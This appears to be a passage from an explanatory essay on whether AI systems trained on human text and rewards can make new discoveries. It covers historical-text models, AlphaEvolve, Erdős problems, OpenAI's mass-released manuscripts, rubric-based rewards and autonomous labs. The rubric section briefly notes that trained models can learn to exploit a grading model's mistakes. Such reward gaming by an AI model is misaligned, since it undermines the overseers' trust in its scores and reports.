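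In the most interesting test so far, Levine and colleagues showed talkie some short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Larger models trained on old text did better than smaller ones, but far worse than models trained on the web. So the model could do a little in a field that didn't exist when its training text was written, but it had examples to work from.

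No one has yet shown a model of this kind making a later discovery. Levine and colleagues present a plan to test whether one could arrive at the helicopter patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. Another project, GPT-1900, is aimed at physics. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a model with 3.29 billion parameters that learned from general text and then physics texts, all from before 1900. The developer planned to add instruction training and then "discovery RL", which would combine old human text with learning from rewards. This model comes before both stages, so it can't show whether they worked.

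If these models failed to find relativity, we could conclude little about human text in general, because the models are weak for other reasons. TypewriterLM correctly answers 43.3 per cent of a set of easy school science questions. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scores 77.4 per cent. Talkie scores 55.8 per cent. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 58 times as many tokens as talkie in its first stage of training alone. Old text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on careful human ones, though simple cleaning raises this to 70 per cent. They plan to collect more than a trillion tokens and train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

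A success would be hard to interpret too, because the model may have learned from later text. Another historical model prints "Digitized by Google", and the training data for the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900. Later knowledge can also enter through fine-tuning. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of web lists after this training. To avoid the problem, Luo and colleagues built every answer in their fine-tuning data from passages printed before 1914, using only words from the passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

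The experimenters themselves know what was discovered later, so their questions can give away part of the answer. Someone who asks a model trained on text up to 1900 what would follow if light had the same speed for every observer has already done much of Einstein's work, because in 1900 it was far from obvious that this was the question to ask.

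## How far learning from results reaches: new mathematics, and fields without a quick check

No model trained only on old books has yet made a discovery that people first made after those books were written. But in 2026, the strongest current models began to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems. These models learned from human text and from rewards, searched for hours before answering, and often had a proof checker to test their work. Any of these could be the source of the new ideas in their solutions.

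### A better way to multiply matrices

The contributions are easiest to separate in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). People supply a first program for a task and a second program that scores it. Language models suggest changes to the first program, the scorer tests each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for further suggestions. The models' parameters stay fixed, so what the system learns is stored only in its collection of programs.

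AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers when those numbers are complex. The standard method takes 64, and a method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can both be applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving grows with the matrix. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, AlphaEvolve's method takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of Strassen's 49⁵, about 10 per cent fewer.

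The language models rewrote a program that looks for such methods by numerical optimization, and the rewritten program found the 48-step method. Results got worse when the researchers stopped reusing earlier programs or when they used only a small language model. So good results depended on both the search and a model that had already learned a lot about programming.

An earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, comes closer to a test of imitation without outcome training. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used a model trained mainly on text and code to help find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496. A checking program sorted through about a million of the model's suggestions. A model can therefore contribute to a new result without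 training on outcomes, if a program can pick out the rare good attempt. But that selection also uses results, so FunSearch doesn't show what imitation could discover alone.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, asked Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, to choose 68 that were difficult and important. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models did. Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time, to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepted.

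GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which don't count towards its score. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
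| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Starting at 1 and doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on this by more than some constant factor, and Astra's disproof means no such constant exists.

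Astra failed in all 172 attempts at the other problems. Most of these problems got only two to five attempts, so the failures don't show that Astra can't solve them. A model with a one in three chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time. The whole exercise cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

People can easily mistake an old solution for a new one. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The 2026 test is much better protected against this mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, and that no tested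 model had a published knowledge cutoff later than June. The models also had no internet access.

All five models had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 and could run Lean while they worked, so human text and an external checker helped them during the attempt as well as in training. But because they all had the same tools and budget, the tools can't explain why only Astra succeeded. Its success must come from how OpenAI built or trained it, possibly through better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both.

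The score may understate how often Astra can find a proof, because Astra also has to translate the proof into Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in a plane, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, and many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

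### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by a model it hadn't released. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service for hard questions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims to have fully solved about 6 per cent of them. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed which problems the model failed to solve.

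The share with machine-checked proofs depends on whether one counts manuscripts or problems. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports such proofs for 300 main results among 719 manuscripts, or 42 per cent. The share of problems was lower at release, when Hindustan Times found Lean code for only 127 of the 372, or 34 per cent.

Some of the other proofs soon failed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according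 to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Independent review has been slow, partly because experts find some of the papers almost unreadable.

The strongest result with a Lean proof concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2. Nobody has proved that, but the model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes up to x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that bound is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

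Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of this theorem is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for it to mean something else, and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. They add that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If so, much of the material came from human mathematics, and the model found a way to combine it that the experts had missed. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result, so the average of three hours is probably a poor guide to the resources it required.

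Lean verifies only the statement written in Lean. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

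Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. The proof also came before the Lean version in a later claim, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) dates the proof to 16 October and the Lean version to a day later. In both cases Lean seems to have tested a finished argument rather than guided the search for it, although OpenAI may have used Lean in training.

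That disproof is public, and three specialists from the University of California, San Diego and MIT are leading a review. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in the required sense. It hasn't published the 1,147-page proof, so only the company and its review committee can assess it.

### What the new theorems refute

The checked manuscripts show that a system that starts from human text can produce results that no person had, even if many of the unchecked ones turn out to be wrong. These results don't strictly contradict Silver and Sutton, who doubted that human data alone could supply new theorems. They also aren't evidence for or against Sutton's view that facts about the physical world have to come from experience.

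They also don't show whether imitation alone would have been enough. OpenAI's researchers give much of the credit to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Alexander Wei, who led the work on an earlier OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, attributed that result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. Wei is well placed to know, but no laboratory has published a comparison of a frontier model with and without outcome training on problems like these. As in the dispute over base models given many attempts, a model trained only to predict text might have reached some of these proofs with enough search and a reliable checker.

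It isn't clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that the mathematicians suspect the model posed these problems itself, and that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about it. If the mathematicians are right, people no longer set all the tasks, which would weaken Patel's description of the tasks as human-furnished playgrounds.

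No one outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of the method either. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland replied that this should count as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

### Whose discovery it was

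A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not where the idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, Information Age, 2026). Whether the allegation is true affects how much of the discovery one could attribute to the model's training, but not whether the proof is valid.

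The same difficulty arose in biology in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory can test whether the enzymes work as described, but finding out what Claude added requires knowing what the group had told it, whether any of that reached the model behind the announcement, and how far the group had already got. Without that information, a model that contributed only a useful last step could appear to have made the whole discovery.

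Attribution can go wrong without any private data. In August, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, while the mathematical arguments came from the model. One result settled the soficity problem, a question in group theory. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told *Scientific American* that two recent papers showed people had still been making progress on the problem, which OpenAI's first press release didn't mention. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the earlier ideas properly in their own paper.

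### Scoring by written criteria

No program can verify a piece of medical advice, a policy proposal or an essay as Lean verifies a proof. Developers can instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, and have another model decide which criteria an answer meets:

score = points earned / most points available

Suppose someone asks about a sudden, severe headache, and the rubric gives 10 points for urging emergency care, 4 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for using plain language, and subtracts 6 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that urges emergency care in plain language earns 12 of 16 possible points, a score of 0.75. If it also recommends the drug, its score falls to 0.375. Reinforcement learning can use this score like any other reward.

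*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medicine. It tests AI systems on 5,000 conversations about health, using 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians helped to write. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against rubrics for medicine and science. The model did better than when it was trained on an overall mark that a judge model gave each answer.

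Rubrics bring human judgement back, but they limit models less than imitation does. In *HealthBench*, physicians given answers by models from 2024 could improve on them, but they could no longer do so with answers by models from April 2025. The models had caught up with physicians at writing answers that meet physicians' criteria.

Rubrics still share the weaknesses of RLHF. The trained model can learn to exploit the marking model's mistakes, and if most doctors believe in a treatment that doesn't work, the criteria will probably reward recommending it.

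The problem is worse where experts disagree about the goal. Graders can use a rubric to check whether a policy paper gives costs and answers the main objections, but not whether the policy would work. Even the policy's results may not settle that, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. For fiction, the only later result may be what readers think. A reader's reaction is a human judgement, and by Silver and Sutton's cake example it is also a grounded reward.

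### Whether skill in mathematics carries over

Developers wouldn't need a good reward in every field if training on mathematics and code also improved a model in other fields. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 open models that further training had made better at reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Rewarding it for correct answers also improved it on many other tasks, whereas training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions often made it worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

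This favours learning from results in a way that scores on mathematics alone can't show. A likely reason is that RL reinforces answers the model already tends to write, so it disturbs the model's other abilities less than copying someone else's text does. But this evidence is about keeping abilities rather than gaining them, and most of the tests still had known answers, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on proofs would give better advice about a contested policy.

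OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad result is a more encouraging example. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools, and former medallists graded them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system had also produced the company's general-purpose agent and its entry in a programming contest. The developers may have rewarded each kind of task separately, so the shared system doesn't necessarily show that learning on one kind of task improved performance on another.

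The more open developers don't rely on transfer alone. The K2 Team and DeepSeek both trained separately for different kinds of task. R1-Zero was good at mathematics but did poorly on users' everyday requests, which suggests that transfer alone isn't enough.

### Experiments as feedback

In the natural sciences, an experiment can supply the reward that a rubric only approximates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, in which robots mixed and heated powders to make compounds that calculations had predicted. Models trained on published papers suggested the first recipes. If a recipe failed, the system used the results to choose another.

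The researchers reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Recipes based on the literature accounted for 35 of them, and learning from failed experiments added the other six. By this count, most of the successes came from human text, and learning from results added compounds for which the text had given no successful recipe. The pace was about three or four targets a day, far slower than self-play in a board game.

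After examining the data, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted, and that the software used to interpret the X-ray measurements had missed the difference. The powders and measurements were real, but the system's reward depended on the software's interpretation of them, and it took experienced chemists to notice that the interpretation was wrong.
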